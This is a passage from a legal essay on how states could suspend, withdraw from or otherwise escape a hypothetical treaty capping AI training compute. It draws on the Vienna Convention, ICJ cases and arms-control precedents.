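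Fitzmaurice warned that breaches differ in kind. A party may fail to do something it promised, refuse to let another party exercise a right, or do something the treaty prohibits. In an AI treaty, examples would be a late report, a data centre closed to inspectors and a training run above the ceiling. The late report would probably not be a material breach. The training run would be, and on a literal reading even a run slightly over the limit would count, because the definition is based on how important the provision is, not how severe the violation is. Shutting out the inspectors would very likely count too, since the other parties have no other good way to know whether the ceiling is being respected.

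If a treaty bans withdrawal, a state that announces its departure anyway and stops performing has repudiated the treaty, which is a material breach under the first half of the definition. The state remains bound, and the other parties gain the rights that Article 60 gives to the victims of such a breach.

If one party to a two-state treaty materially breaches it, the other may end the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, on the ground that Russia was in material breach. At the same time, it gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's exit clause, which was a separate legal ground for no longer complying. Russia denied the breach and then suspended its own obligations. If the treaty had barred withdrawal, the United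 States would still have had material breach as a ground for suspension.

If a state breaches a treaty with more than two parties, the others may unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either for that state or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach may act alone, but only by suspending the treaty between itself and that state. This rule suits reciprocal duties. For example, if Peru broke a visa-free travel treaty by requiring visas from Chileans, Chile could suspend visa-free travel for Peruvians, but Norway, whose citizens could still enter Peru without visas, could not.

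Suspending a disarmament treaty only towards the state in breach would be useless, because a state can't rearm towards just one of its neighbours. Article 60 therefore has a special rule for treaties where a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position regarding further performance. Any party except the one in breach may then suspend the treaty "with respect to itself", meaning towards all other parties, including those that have complied. The International Law Commission had disarmament treaties in mind when it drafted this rule.

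If the five-state ceiling is a treaty of this character, one material breach gives each of the other four states a right to stop complying with the ceiling. A clause banning withdrawal does not prevent this, because a state that stops complying on this ground has not withdrawn. It is disputed whether restraint on AI should be conditional in this way, but the parties are free to decide. Any provision in the treaty on what happens after a breach takes precedence over Article 60, so they could agree that the ceiling continues to bind the four, or that the four may suspend it only by a joint decision. If the parties want a commitment that survives the first violation, they have to address suspension after a breach as well as withdrawal.

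The right to suspend also has limits. A party must normally notify the others and wait three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If any party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. Suspension is meant to be temporary. Fitzmaurice wrote that justified non-performance "looks towards" a return to performance once its cause has gone, and Article 72 of the Convention forbids parties to obstruct that return in the meantime. That duty is easier to respect with visas than with frontier AI, because a model trained during the suspension would still exist after it.

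None of these rights to suspend or terminate applies to provisions protecting the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character. This exception, which the Vienna conference added on a Swiss proposal, keeps integral duties in force after a breach. If one army kills its prisoners of war, its enemy must still feed and house the prisoners it holds.

The exception makes practical sense, but its theoretical basis is less clear. Craven's *Legal Differentiation and the Concept of the Human Rights Treaty* (2000) considers three possible reasons for it: other states may have no specific legal interest in the default, individuals are the innocent victims of the breach, or the interests of the international community are at stake. The choice among these reasons could matter for AI. Supporters of a ceiling might say that it protects everyone alive and that the community's interest in it is as strong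 as in any humanitarian rule. But the exception covers provisions that protect human beings, and a limit on computer operations protects them only indirectly. The same is true of a limit on warheads, which lawyers have never treated as humanitarian in this sense. The four states should therefore not rely on the exception to preserve their treaty.

### Duties owed to all that a state may still end

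A state can owe a treaty duty to every other party and still end that duty by giving notice, as the Paris Agreement shows. Article 28 lets a party withdraw by written notice at any time after its first three years in the agreement, with effect one year later. The United States gave notice on 27 January 2025. Six months later the ICJ declared that parties owe their duties under the agreement to all the other parties. The American withdrawal still took effect on 27 January 2026. Until then, any party could have objected to an American breach of the agreement. After that, the United States had no duties under the agreement, though it may still have had duties under customary law.

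The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to an AI treaty because it bans a dangerous technology and provides for inspections to verify compliance. Each party promises all the others never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The convention has no end date, but a party may leave on ninety days' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in jeopardy, much as under the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

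Even the treaties on which the ICJ based the idea of duties owed to all the parties have exit clauses. A state can leave the Convention against Torture by giving a year's notice. The Genocide Convention came into force in January 1951 for ten years and then renews for five years at a time, except for parties that give notice at least six months before a period ends. Myanmar could leave in January 2031 by giving notice no later than July 2030, though it would still owe the reparation the court has ordered.

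Conversely, some treaties between two states, in which each owes its duties only to the other, are much harder to leave.

| Treaty | To whom a party owes its duties | How a party may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture | All other parties | One year's notice |
| Paris Agreement | All other parties | One year's notice, after three years as a party |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | All other parties | Only with the consent of all the others |
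| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ended 2002) | One other state | Six months' notice, if supreme interests were in jeopardy |
| Indus Waters Treaty | One other state | Only by a new treaty between the two |

The Convention against Torture and the Covenant show most clearly that owing a duty to all the other parties does not settle how long the duty lasts. Both treaties protect basic rights and prohibit torture, and any party has a legal interest in how the others perform. But the Convention has an exit clause and the Covenant does not, and that difference decides whether a state may leave. To know how long a duty lasts, a lawyer has to look at the exit clause or, if there isn't one, at what the parties intended.

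No state can give notice to leave the ban on genocide in general international law, because the ban is customary and customary law has no notice procedure for any of its rules. That includes rules that operate between pairs of states, such as the duty not to arrest a visiting foreign minister. The ban therefore does not show that duties owed to the whole international community are harder to leave than the treaty duties in the examples, even though a state cannot resign from that community.

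Under the Vienna Convention, owing a duty to more states can make it harder to end. Article 36 lets the parties to a treaty give a right to a state that has not joined, or to all states. Under Article 37, they may not revoke that right without the outside state's consent if they intended it to be irrevocable. Suppose the five promised every country that none of them would exceed the ceiling, and made clear that they could not take this back. They could then no longer cancel the promise by unanimous agreement among themselves, because the other states would also have to consent. If they did not intend the right to be irrevocable, they would remain free to cancel it. The five would also have to make clear that the promise continued to bind a party after it left the treaty.

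### Why the two ideas are so often joined

The climate opinion suggests that duties owed to all states (*erga omnes*) need not be permanent, since they now include duties under the Paris Agreement, which states can leave. The best-known examples can give the opposite impression because the bans on genocide, slavery and aggression are also peremptory norms, which bind a state whatever treaties it joins or leaves.

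Duties owed to all states are also harder to escape by agreement. When two states exchange promises, either can release the other. If the United States and China were both parties to a ceiling owed to all states, they could not lawfully excuse each other from it in a private deal. Craven similarly argues that two parties to a human rights treaty would achieve nothing by agreeing to suspend it between themselves, because each would still owe the same standard of treatment to all the other parties. A state could still, however, use any right to withdraw that the treaty expressly grants.

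Some judges have argued that a treaty's character can determine whether it binds a state. In 1996 the ICJ had to consider whether Bosnia and Yugoslavia were bound by the Genocide Convention after the old Yugoslav federation, which had been a party, broke up. Judge Christopher Weeramantry argued, as Craven recounts, that the convention is a commitment to shared values instead of an exchange of benefits, and that new states therefore inherit it automatically, whether or not they wish to. The Human Rights Committee used similar reasoning the following year, when it told North Korea that the rights in the Covenant belong to the people and not to the government. Both arguments concern the protection of individuals. Neither shows that a treaty's character can override an exit clause, and the Genocide Convention has one that lets states leave every five years.

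If a state breaks a duty owed to 150 states rather than one, any of them may protest, and the same governments are likely to resent a lawful withdrawal. This can also make leaving politically harder, but the United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice.

Negotiators who want both properties in an AI treaty therefore need two provisions. One would state that each party owes compliance with the ceiling to all the others, or to all states, and that any of them may invoke a breach. The other would bar withdrawal or specify which duties outlast it. The first provision would help the sixth party, which has no data centres, because that party could challenge a prohibited training run without proving that the run had harmed it. But if the treaty also allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, a state planning such a run could give notice, wait three months and then begin without breaching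 the treaty.

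## Duties that continue after a state has left

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty is by default released from any duty to keep performing it. This default favours a state that leaves before it begins a training run above the treaty's ceiling. Some duties still survive withdrawal because they arose before the state left, because the treaty provides that they continue, or because they have a source outside the treaty.

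### What a state owes for its time as a party

Article 70 preserves any right, obligation or legal situation that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before the withdrawal. If one of the five states secretly trained a prohibited model in the third year and left in the fourth, it would still owe the others reparation, although they could waive their claims. But Article 70 would not stop that state from starting a new training run after it left.

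The Rome Statute sets out the same principle in more detail. This 1998 treaty created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Under Article 127, a state can leave on one year's notice, but it must still pay its arrears and cooperate with investigations that began while it was a party. Its withdrawal also does not affect any matter the court was already considering.

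The Philippines' withdrawal from the ICC tested this last rule. In February 2018 the ICC's prosecutor announced a preliminary examination of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". This is the stage before the prosecutor asks judges to authorise an investigation. Five weeks later the Philippines gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect on 17 March 2019. The judges authorised an investigation only in September 2021. Duterte's lawyers argued that this was too late, because the Philippines was no longer a party.

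In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), a majority of the appeals judges rejected this argument. They held that a preliminary examination is a matter under consideration, so the court can still deal with crimes committed while the Philippines was a party. *A Not So Clean Break* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that they thought it would defeat the treaty's purpose if a state could escape the court by leaving as soon as the prosecutor took an interest in it. Duterte's counsel, Nicholas Kaufman, complained to GMA Network that the court could now open an investigation even twenty years after a withdrawal. He has a point, because although the prosecutor must start the examination before the withdrawal takes effect, the judges set no fixed limit on how long it may last.

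The day after that judgment, other ICC judges confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity (ICC, *Situation in the Philippines*, 2026). The trial opened on 30 November 2026, and Duterte pleaded not guilty (*Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial*, 2026). The charges list 84 murders and two attempted murders between November 2011 and March 2019 (The Korea Times, *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court over drug crackdown*, 2026). The trial will probably last months, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

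Article 127 allowed the case against Duterte to continue after the Philippines withdrew, but he is in The Hague because the Philippine authorities arrested him in March 2025 and handed him over. By then his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, had fallen out with the Duterte family. Burundi, which left the ICC in 2017, has not become similarly willing to cooperate. It is still obliged to, because the court authorised an investigation there before the withdrawal took effect, but Ochoa reports that murder and torture have continued with near total impunity.

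An AI treaty could copy this rule, so that any inspection already under way would continue after a state left. It could also trigger an inspection automatically whenever a state gave notice of withdrawal. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) recommends studying the ICC as a model, but accepts that it does not fully suit AI. A major difficulty is that the ICC deals with crimes already committed, whereas a ceiling is meant to prevent training runs that exceed it.

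### Clauses that delay an exit or outlast it

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians in wartime, delay withdrawal itself. A party may normally leave on one year's notice, but if it is at war when it gives notice, it remains bound until peace has been concluded and the people the conventions protect have been released and repatriated. A government therefore cannot use withdrawal to end its duties to prisoners it still holds. No state has ever left, so nobody knows how well the delay would work against a government determined to ignore it.

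If an AI treaty delayed withdrawal until a condition was met, the hard part would be choosing the condition. The end of an AI race is hard to recognise, unlike a peace agreement. The parties could instead delay withdrawal until inspectors certify that the departing state has handed over the chips it acquired under the treaty. But if rivals controlled the inspectorate, they might refuse to certify the handover, which would prevent the state from ever leaving.

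A treaty can let a state leave but keep some of its duties in force afterwards. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this, because it releases a departing state from further duties only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a state's withdrawal. Italy left at the start of 2016 and weeks later refused a British oil company, Rockhopper, permission to produce oil off its coast. In 2022 arbitrators ordered Italy to pay the company about €190 million. Another panel annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, unrelated to the twenty-year rule.

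The simplest way to make a compute ceiling outlast membership is probably to write into the treaty that the ceiling continues to bind a party after it leaves, for a fixed period or indefinitely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty similarly places disarmament duties on departing states. The parties and the former party could still agree to end such a duty, as European Union governments have tried to do among themselves with the twenty-year rule.

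Unless the clause said otherwise, the ceiling that still bound a former party would stay at its level on the day that state left. The remaining parties would keep lowering their own ceilings as training methods improved, but the former party would not have agreed to those reductions. Ten years later, the former party might be able to build a dangerous system without breaking its promise. To prevent this, the treaty would have to bind former parties to later reductions, and states would have to accept in advance decisions on which they would have no vote after leaving.

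### Promises to states outside the treaty

Most states have no large data centres and might never join the treaty, but a dangerous model would threaten them as well. The closest equivalent to a duty owed to these outside states is a right, granted under Articles 36 and 37 of the Vienna Convention, that the five parties could revoke only with the outside states' consent. The outside states would not have to formally accept this right, because under Article 36 their assent is presumed until they indicate otherwise.

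The Permanent Court of International Justice warned in 1932 against lightly presuming that a treaty gives an outside state a right rather than just a benefit. The treaty would therefore have to state the right explicitly, and especially what happens to it when a party withdraws. Article 37 prevents "the parties" from revoking the right, but it does not address a party that leaves on its own under an exit clause. That state could argue that its promise lasted only while it was a party.

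An irrevocable right would also be hard to adjust. If some 190 countries each held a right to the ceiling, any one of them might block a change to it, even if researchers had found the ceiling useless or harmful. The five could avoid this by providing that the outside states decide collectively, for example by a two-thirds vote of the UN General Assembly.

In practice, outside states may also fail to defend their rights. The Treaty of Versailles opened Germany's Kiel Canal to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany. In 1936 the German government repudiated that arrangement and met little resistance.

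A state can also bind itself without a treaty. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the ICJ over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The following year, the French president and his ministers announced publicly that the 1974 tests would be its last in the atmosphere. The court held by nine votes to six that these statements bound France, so there was nothing left to decide. The statements were binding because France had made them publicly and with the intention of being bound. No other state had to accept the commitment or give anything in return.

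The judges added that France had not reserved an arbitrary power to reconsider, which leaves open reconsideration on non-arbitrary grounds. In 2006 the International Law Commission listed three relevant factors: anything the declaration says about revocation, how far other states have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. A declaration is therefore easier to end than a treaty duty with no exit clause.

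Courts also interpret declarations narrowly. When France announced underground nuclear tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its earlier case against France, but the ICJ refused because that case had concerned atmospheric tests. An AI declaration could fail in the same way. A state that promised never to train a model with more than a certain number of operations could still run millions of copies of a smaller one.

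A leader's careless remark is unlikely to bind their state. In 1986 an ICJ chamber found that Mali's president had not bound his country when he told a journalist that Mali would accept a commission's findings on its border with Burkina Faso. The chamber reasoned that the two countries could easily have made a formal agreement. The ICJ would probably take a similar view of an American or Chinese president's remarks to reporters about AI, since the two governments are already negotiating.

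The five states could still use declarations to back up the treaty. On the day it ratified the treaty, each could lodge a declaration with the UN promising to respect the ceiling whether or not it remained a party. Withdrawing from the treaty would not affect that promise, and the declaration could list the few circumstances in which the promise would lapse.

### Rules that bind a state without its promise

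Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty must still perform any duty in it that international law imposes independently of the treaty. Such duties usually come from custom. The United States, for example, has left the Paris Agreement but is still bound by the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The ICJ also treated custom as separate from treaty law in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for armed rebels. An American reservation kept the court from applying the UN Charter, so it applied the customary ban on the use of force.

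States cannot end a customary rule by giving notice, but they can change it through later practice. Two states can also usually agree to set it aside between themselves. A state that objects clearly and consistently while the rule is forming may be exempt from it, which would matter a great deal if the objector were the United States or China.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a ceiling on AI under customary law is a long way off. In 1996 the ICJ found no comprehensive customary ban on nuclear weapons, even though no state had used one in war for half a century, because states disagreed about whether this restraint reflected a legal duty and several openly relied on nuclear deterrence. States have no record of restraint with frontier AI.

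A treaty can help establish a customary rule. In the Genocide Convention, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law, which implies that the rule existed before the treaty. The parties to an AI treaty could similarly confirm that every state must keep advanced AI under human control. If other states accepted this as law and acted on it, the duty would still bind a state that later left the treaty. But custom is much better suited to such a general duty than to a threshold for computing operations that the parties revise every year.

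Peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, are stronger still, because they bind even states that have persistently objected to them. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a norm becomes peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts that no departure from it is permissible, and only a later norm of the same rank can modify it. Article 64 adds that a new peremptory norm voids any existing treaty that conflicts with it. No limit on AI has anything like that acceptance. A compute ceiling would be a bad candidate even with such acceptance, because governments could adjust it only by replacing it with another peremptory norm.

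The UN Security Council can act faster, because its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind all UN members. Resolution 1540, which it passed unanimously in April 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors and to pass laws for this purpose. The core duties have no end date. Only the Council could repeal them, and any of its five permanent members could veto the repeal.

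The United States and China could each veto a binding UN Security Council resolution on AI, but if they let one pass without an end date, neither could later undo it alone. However, a permanent member that broke the resolution could veto any enforcement measures against itself.

Resolution 1540's duty to control non-state actors would also fit AI imperfectly, because the resolution defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a state's lawful authority. Most frontier developers are private companies, but a company that trained a model under a government licence would fall outside that definition. An AI resolution would therefore have to restrict what states may license.

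The UN Security Council has already imposed treaty duties on a state that claimed to have left. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Five days after the test, the Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons and comply with the obligations of the treaty's parties, but North Korea has since tested five more weapons.

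### Whether states already have a duty to regulate AI

If general international law already required states to guard against extinction from AI, no state could end that duty by leaving a treaty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a law review article, argue that it does. Their case has six steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about whether the threat is real, but the probability is not zero.
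2. International law contains a precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, if damage could be serious or irreversible, states must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures.
3. This principle extends beyond the environment. States also apply it to food safety, chemicals and biotechnology, and its original purpose was to protect people.
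4. The principle can require states to act and does not merely excuse them for acting. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked it to due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care, and held that a state fails in this duty if it disregards plausible signs of risk.
5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create and those that cross borders. Human rights bodies increasingly read this duty in a precautionary way.
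6. States must therefore assess the risks of AI and regulate its development, through such means as licensing and supervision.

The first step is modest, and even many sceptics could accept it. The second and third are more doubtful, as the article's footnotes show. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist on the principle, wrote in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. The 2011 chamber saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. Later decisions have strengthened the principle, but the article's main examples are still about pollution and climate change.

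Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker reading of the fourth step, on which precaution permits a state to regulate but does not require it to. The Rio wording bars only one excuse for delay, the lack of scientific certainty, so a government could still refuse to restrict AI because it fears falling behind a rival. It could even claim to be acting with precaution if it thought the rival's lead was the graver danger.

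The article also suggests that developers should have to prove their systems are safe before selling them, but concedes that this version of the principle lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the ICJ said that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but that this did not reverse the burden of proof.

John McGinnis, an American law professor, also objects that regulation would sacrifice assured benefits to avoid a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration's test is whether measures are cost-effective, which does not require weighing all their costs against all their benefits. They add that McGinnis relies on Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle, yet Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability. Their reply gives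 a good reason to regulate AI, but it does not show that the law requires regulation.

The human rights cases in the fifth step are the best support for the argument, though they support it less than the article suggests. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a 1993 methane explosion at a rubbish tip. Experts had warned the authorities of that danger two years earlier, and scientists did not dispute that methane explodes. Druzin and colleagues also cite a case in which the Human Rights Committee considered the threat that rising seas would pose to Australian islanders in ten to fifteen years. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders, and a government could make the same argument about AI.

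The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is also hard to apply to the two states that matter most, China and the United States. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it, so any duty on China would have to come from customary international law. The United States is a party, but it rejects the Human Rights Committee's view that the duty to protect life extends to people outside its territory.

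There is even less state practice. Druzin and colleagues themselves write that existing rules on AI do not address extinction. They note that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and that California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill aimed at catastrophic harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the international codes, principles and treaties on AI and reports that many researchers consider them insufficient.

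In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice that treats loss of control over a model as a systemic risk. Two months later, California passed a law that makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. But a practice supports a customary rule only if states follow it because they think the law requires it, and no government appears to have given that reason for regulating AI.

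Druzin and colleagues could answer that they rely on a general principle of law, which states must recognise but need not have applied uniformly to each new technology. This reply is fair, because due diligence has always applied to dangers that nobody foresaw when the rule arose. But the argument then depends even more on its second and third steps, because states have clearly recognised precaution only in other fields.

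The most defensible version of the claim is therefore that a state which knows of a serious risk from AI developers on its territory probably has to look into it and take reasonable steps to protect people. This duty would outlast membership of any treaty. But human rights courts leave states considerable freedom to choose the means, and the article does not specify what form regulation should take. A state that left the treaty could plausibly claim to meet the duty by studying the risks, setting safety conditions and licensing its own training run above the ceiling.

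## Ways out that remain when withdrawal is barred

If the five states write a ban on withdrawal into their treaty, a government that wants to escape the compute ceiling can still try other routes. Under Article 42 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party may end or suspend a treaty only on a ground that the treaty or the Convention provides. One such ground is another party's material breach, which could let each of the other states suspend the ceiling after a prohibited training run. The Convention also recognises a fundamental change of circumstances and the impossibility of performing the treaty. Outside the Convention, a state may plead necessity to excuse a breach. It may also declare a suspension on doubtful grounds, or change its domestic law so that its companies no longer have to respect the ceiling.

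### Fundamental change of circumstances

Article 62 of the Convention lets a party leave or suspend a treaty if the circumstances behind it have changed fundamentally. In its 1966 commentary, the International Law Commission called this rule a "safety-valve". The Commission feared that a state might eventually act outside the law if a treaty came to place an undue burden on it and the other parties refused any change. It expected few such cases, since most modern treaties are short or let the parties leave on notice. A permanent treaty that bars withdrawal has neither feature, so Article 62 would matter more to its parties than it usually does.

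The Commission kept the rule narrow by setting five conditions, all of which a state must meet:

1. The change affects circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty.
2. The change is fundamental.
3. The parties did not foresee it.
4. Those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent to be bound.
5. The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

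A state also cannot invoke Article 62 if the change results from its own breach of a duty to another party, or if the treaty establishes a boundary.

In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* case (1997), the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had not met these conditions. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then communist, had agreed to build two linked systems of dams and locks on the Danube for electricity, shipping and flood protection. After intense criticism at home, Hungary stopped most of its share of the work in 1989. In May 1992 it gave six days' notice to end the treaty, which had no exit clause. Slovakia took over the dispute when Czechoslovakia broke up.

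Hungary argued that politics, the project's profitability, environmental knowledge and environmental law had all changed since 1977. The court accepted that the political situation had been relevant to the treaty, but held that it was not an essential basis of consent to a project about energy, floods and navigation. It found that the project might have become less profitable, but not by enough to transform what each side had promised to do. Nor did it think the new developments in environmental knowledge and law had been "completely unforeseen". The treaty already required both states to protect water quality and nature, and they could have used those provisions to adapt the project.

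The court held, by eleven votes to four, that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. It also held that the treaty had survived breaches by both states. The ruling kept the treaty in force but did not lead the states to carry it out. Hungary never built the dam at Nagymaros, and in 2017 Slovakia dropped its request for a further judgment.

In 1961 Iceland agreed that Britain could take any dispute over a further extension of Icelandic fishing limits to the ICJ. When Britain did so in 1972, Iceland objected that circumstances had changed, partly because modern fleets could catch far more fish. The ICJ rejected this argument, holding that a change can release a state from an obligation only if it makes performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". Better fishing technology had not changed Iceland's obligation to let the court settle the dispute.

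The ICJ has never released a state from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but the plea sometimes succeeds elsewhere. In 1991 the European Community suspended a trade agreement with Yugoslavia because of the war there. Seven years later its own Court of Justice upheld the decision in the *Racke* case, partly because the agreement depended on Yugoslavia being at peace and having institutions able to carry it out. The court asked only whether the Community had made an obvious mistake, a more lenient test than the ICJ applied to Hungary.

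A government might also use Article 62 against a clause that keeps the ceiling in force after a state leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty has a similar clause, which lasts twenty years. According to the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a state may invoke changed circumstances only exceptionally. The Energy Charter has an interest in its own treaty's survival, but the ICJ's decisions support this view.

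Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI quickly, but Article 62 would rarely let them leave a treaty for that reason alone. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted to exclude changes of policy altogether, while others thought that a complete political realignment might justify ending an alliance. The Commission concluded that its definition already ruled out attempts to end a treaty merely because a government had changed its policy. A new president who thought the danger from AI was exaggerated would therefore need to show that something outside the government had changed.

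### When a state outside the treaty catches up

Finke thinks Article 62 would probably apply in a more serious case, where a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties have. His example is a state that was far behind but acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build the facilities.

Suppose this happens in the sixth year of the five-state treaty, and one of the five notifies the others that it is invoking Article 62 and will train a model above the ceiling before the outsider does.

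The state could show that circumstances had changed since the treaty began, when only the five could build frontier systems. It could also plausibly call the change fundamental if the outsider was about to overtake them, but not if it had only announced an ambitious plan.

Whether the five's lead was an essential basis of their consent depends on why they accepted the ceiling. If each wanted to stop the others from pulling ahead, it probably was, since none would knowingly have held back to let an outsider overtake them. If they feared losing control of an advanced system, the outsider's project makes that fear more urgent but does not make it safer to build another dangerous system. The preamble and the negotiating record would be important evidence. The departing state's case would be stronger, for example, if the five had refused to let the treaty come into force until every country with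 large data centres had joined.

The departing state would have more trouble showing that the change had radically transformed its obligations. Its main duty, not to train above a certain level, is the same. Restraint now puts it at a greater disadvantage, but the ICJ was not persuaded that the reduced profitability of a dam had transformed Hungary's duties. The state could reply that the five had promised to hold back together from a position of safety, and that holding back while a rival overtakes them is an essentially different undertaking. A court might accept this argument if the outsider's system directly threatened the parties' security.

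The requirement that the parties did not foresee the change is the hardest to meet. Finke quotes it, but when he proposes his scenario he considers only whether the change would affect the basis of consent and transform the obligations. His paper assumes that some states outside the agreement could have a modest ability to develop frontier AI, and it recommends a withdrawal clause largely because one of them might catch up. Negotiators who had read the paper could hardly claim later that nobody had thought of this. The claim would be difficult even for those who had not read it, because states already restrict chip exports to keep rivals from catching up.

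The departing state might answer that the parties had foreseen a general possibility but not the particular event. They might have expected a rival with a huge data centre and instead met a small country whose researchers had found a way to train equally capable models with a hundredth of the computing operations. That would be a better case. But the ICJ asked only whether developments of that kind were completely unforeseen, not whether Hungary had foreseen each new finding about the Danube. Everyone in AI expects training methods to improve, so probably only a leap far outside those expectations would qualify. An argument based on Finke's scenario, in which an outsider buys chips and builds a data centre, would probably fail.

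The departing state could also lose the argument through its own conduct. It could not rely on a change caused by its own breach of the treaty, such as selling the outsider the chips. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, it would also lose the right to invoke the change if it knew the facts and accepted by its conduct that the treaty remained in force. A government might be in that position if it watched the outsider build for three years and continued to use the inspectorate's reports on its rivals.

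Negotiators could settle most questions about changed circumstances in advance by recording the changes they foresee. A clause might read: "The Parties have foreseen that a State outside this Treaty may acquire the means to train a model above the ceiling. No Party may invoke that event as a ground for withdrawal or suspension." They could add other foreseeable changes, such as a sharp fall in the computing needed for a given capability, a change of government or a finding that some advanced systems are safe. Listing a change would make it harder to call it unforeseen. A general promise never to invoke any change of circumstances would be less certain to hold, because the International Law Commission based the rule on fairness rather than on the parties' presumed intentions.

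Naming the danger without offering the parties a remedy would be unwise. Earlier arms treaties allowed for change without requiring a state to leave. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let a party call a conference if changed circumstances materially affected the needs of its naval defence. It also provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments.

The London Naval Treaty of 1936, between Britain, the United States and France, allowed a party to exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty built ships above them. The party could go as far as it thought its security required, after notifying and consulting the others. Japan had refused to join and would not say whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, the treaty's limit. In 1938 the three parties used the clause and agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. The treaty survived,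 but war broke out the following year and few of the limits remained in effect for long.

An AI treaty could similarly let the five raise the ceiling by joint decision if inspectors or intelligence services confirmed that an outsider was close to exceeding it. The decision should specify how far the ceiling would rise and for how long, since otherwise any new data centre abroad might serve as an excuse to end the limit. Such a clause would also make it harder for a state that went ahead alone to invoke Article 62. In the Danube case, the court pointed to the treaty's own provisions for adapting to change when it rejected Hungary's plea.

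### Impossibility and necessity

Under Article 61, a party may leave a treaty if something indispensable for carrying it out permanently disappears, such as when an island sinks or a river dries up. If the disappearance is temporary, the party may only suspend the treaty. At the Vienna conference, some states wanted the rule to cover a government that could not make certain payments because of serious financial difficulties, but the conference chose a narrower rule. A party cannot rely on an impossibility that it caused by its own breach.

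Hungary argued that a joint investment compatible with the environment had become impossible. The International Court of Justice did not decide whether such an arrangement could be an "object" whose disappearance makes a treaty impossible to perform, because Hungary could still have renegotiated the balance between the economy and the environment. The court added that if joint operation was no longer possible, this was originally because Hungary had not done its share of the work.

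A compute ceiling will almost never become impossible to respect, since a state can always refrain from starting a training run. The duties that support the ceiling could more easily become impossible to perform. If the parties must fit every large data centre with a monitoring chip that only one factory makes, and an earthquake destroys that factory, they could stop installing new chips until another factory could supply them, but they would still have to respect the ceiling.

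Necessity excuses a breach but does not end the treaty. Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows a state to plead necessity only if breaching the obligation is its sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously damage an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the peril or if the obligation excludes the plea.

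Hungary feared for Budapest's drinking water, and the ICJ readily agreed that the environment was an essential interest. But the danger was mostly long-term and uncertain, and Hungary had other options, such as treating river water. The court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but scientific doubts about a dam's possible effects were not enough. Even a successful plea of necessity would not have ended the treaty. It would have excused Hungary from performing it only while the necessity lasted, and Hungary itself accepted that it would still have to compensate its treaty partner.

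In an AI dispute, a state under heavy cyberattack by another country's AI systems could make the plea, arguing that only a model above the ceiling could defend its power grid. If the attacks were under way, the peril would be easier to prove than Hungary's. The state would still have to show that it could not protect the grid by other means, such as disconnecting systems from the internet, repairing software or asking the other parties for help. If the parties had set the ceiling because they feared a system that nobody could control, training the defensive model might also endanger everyone else.

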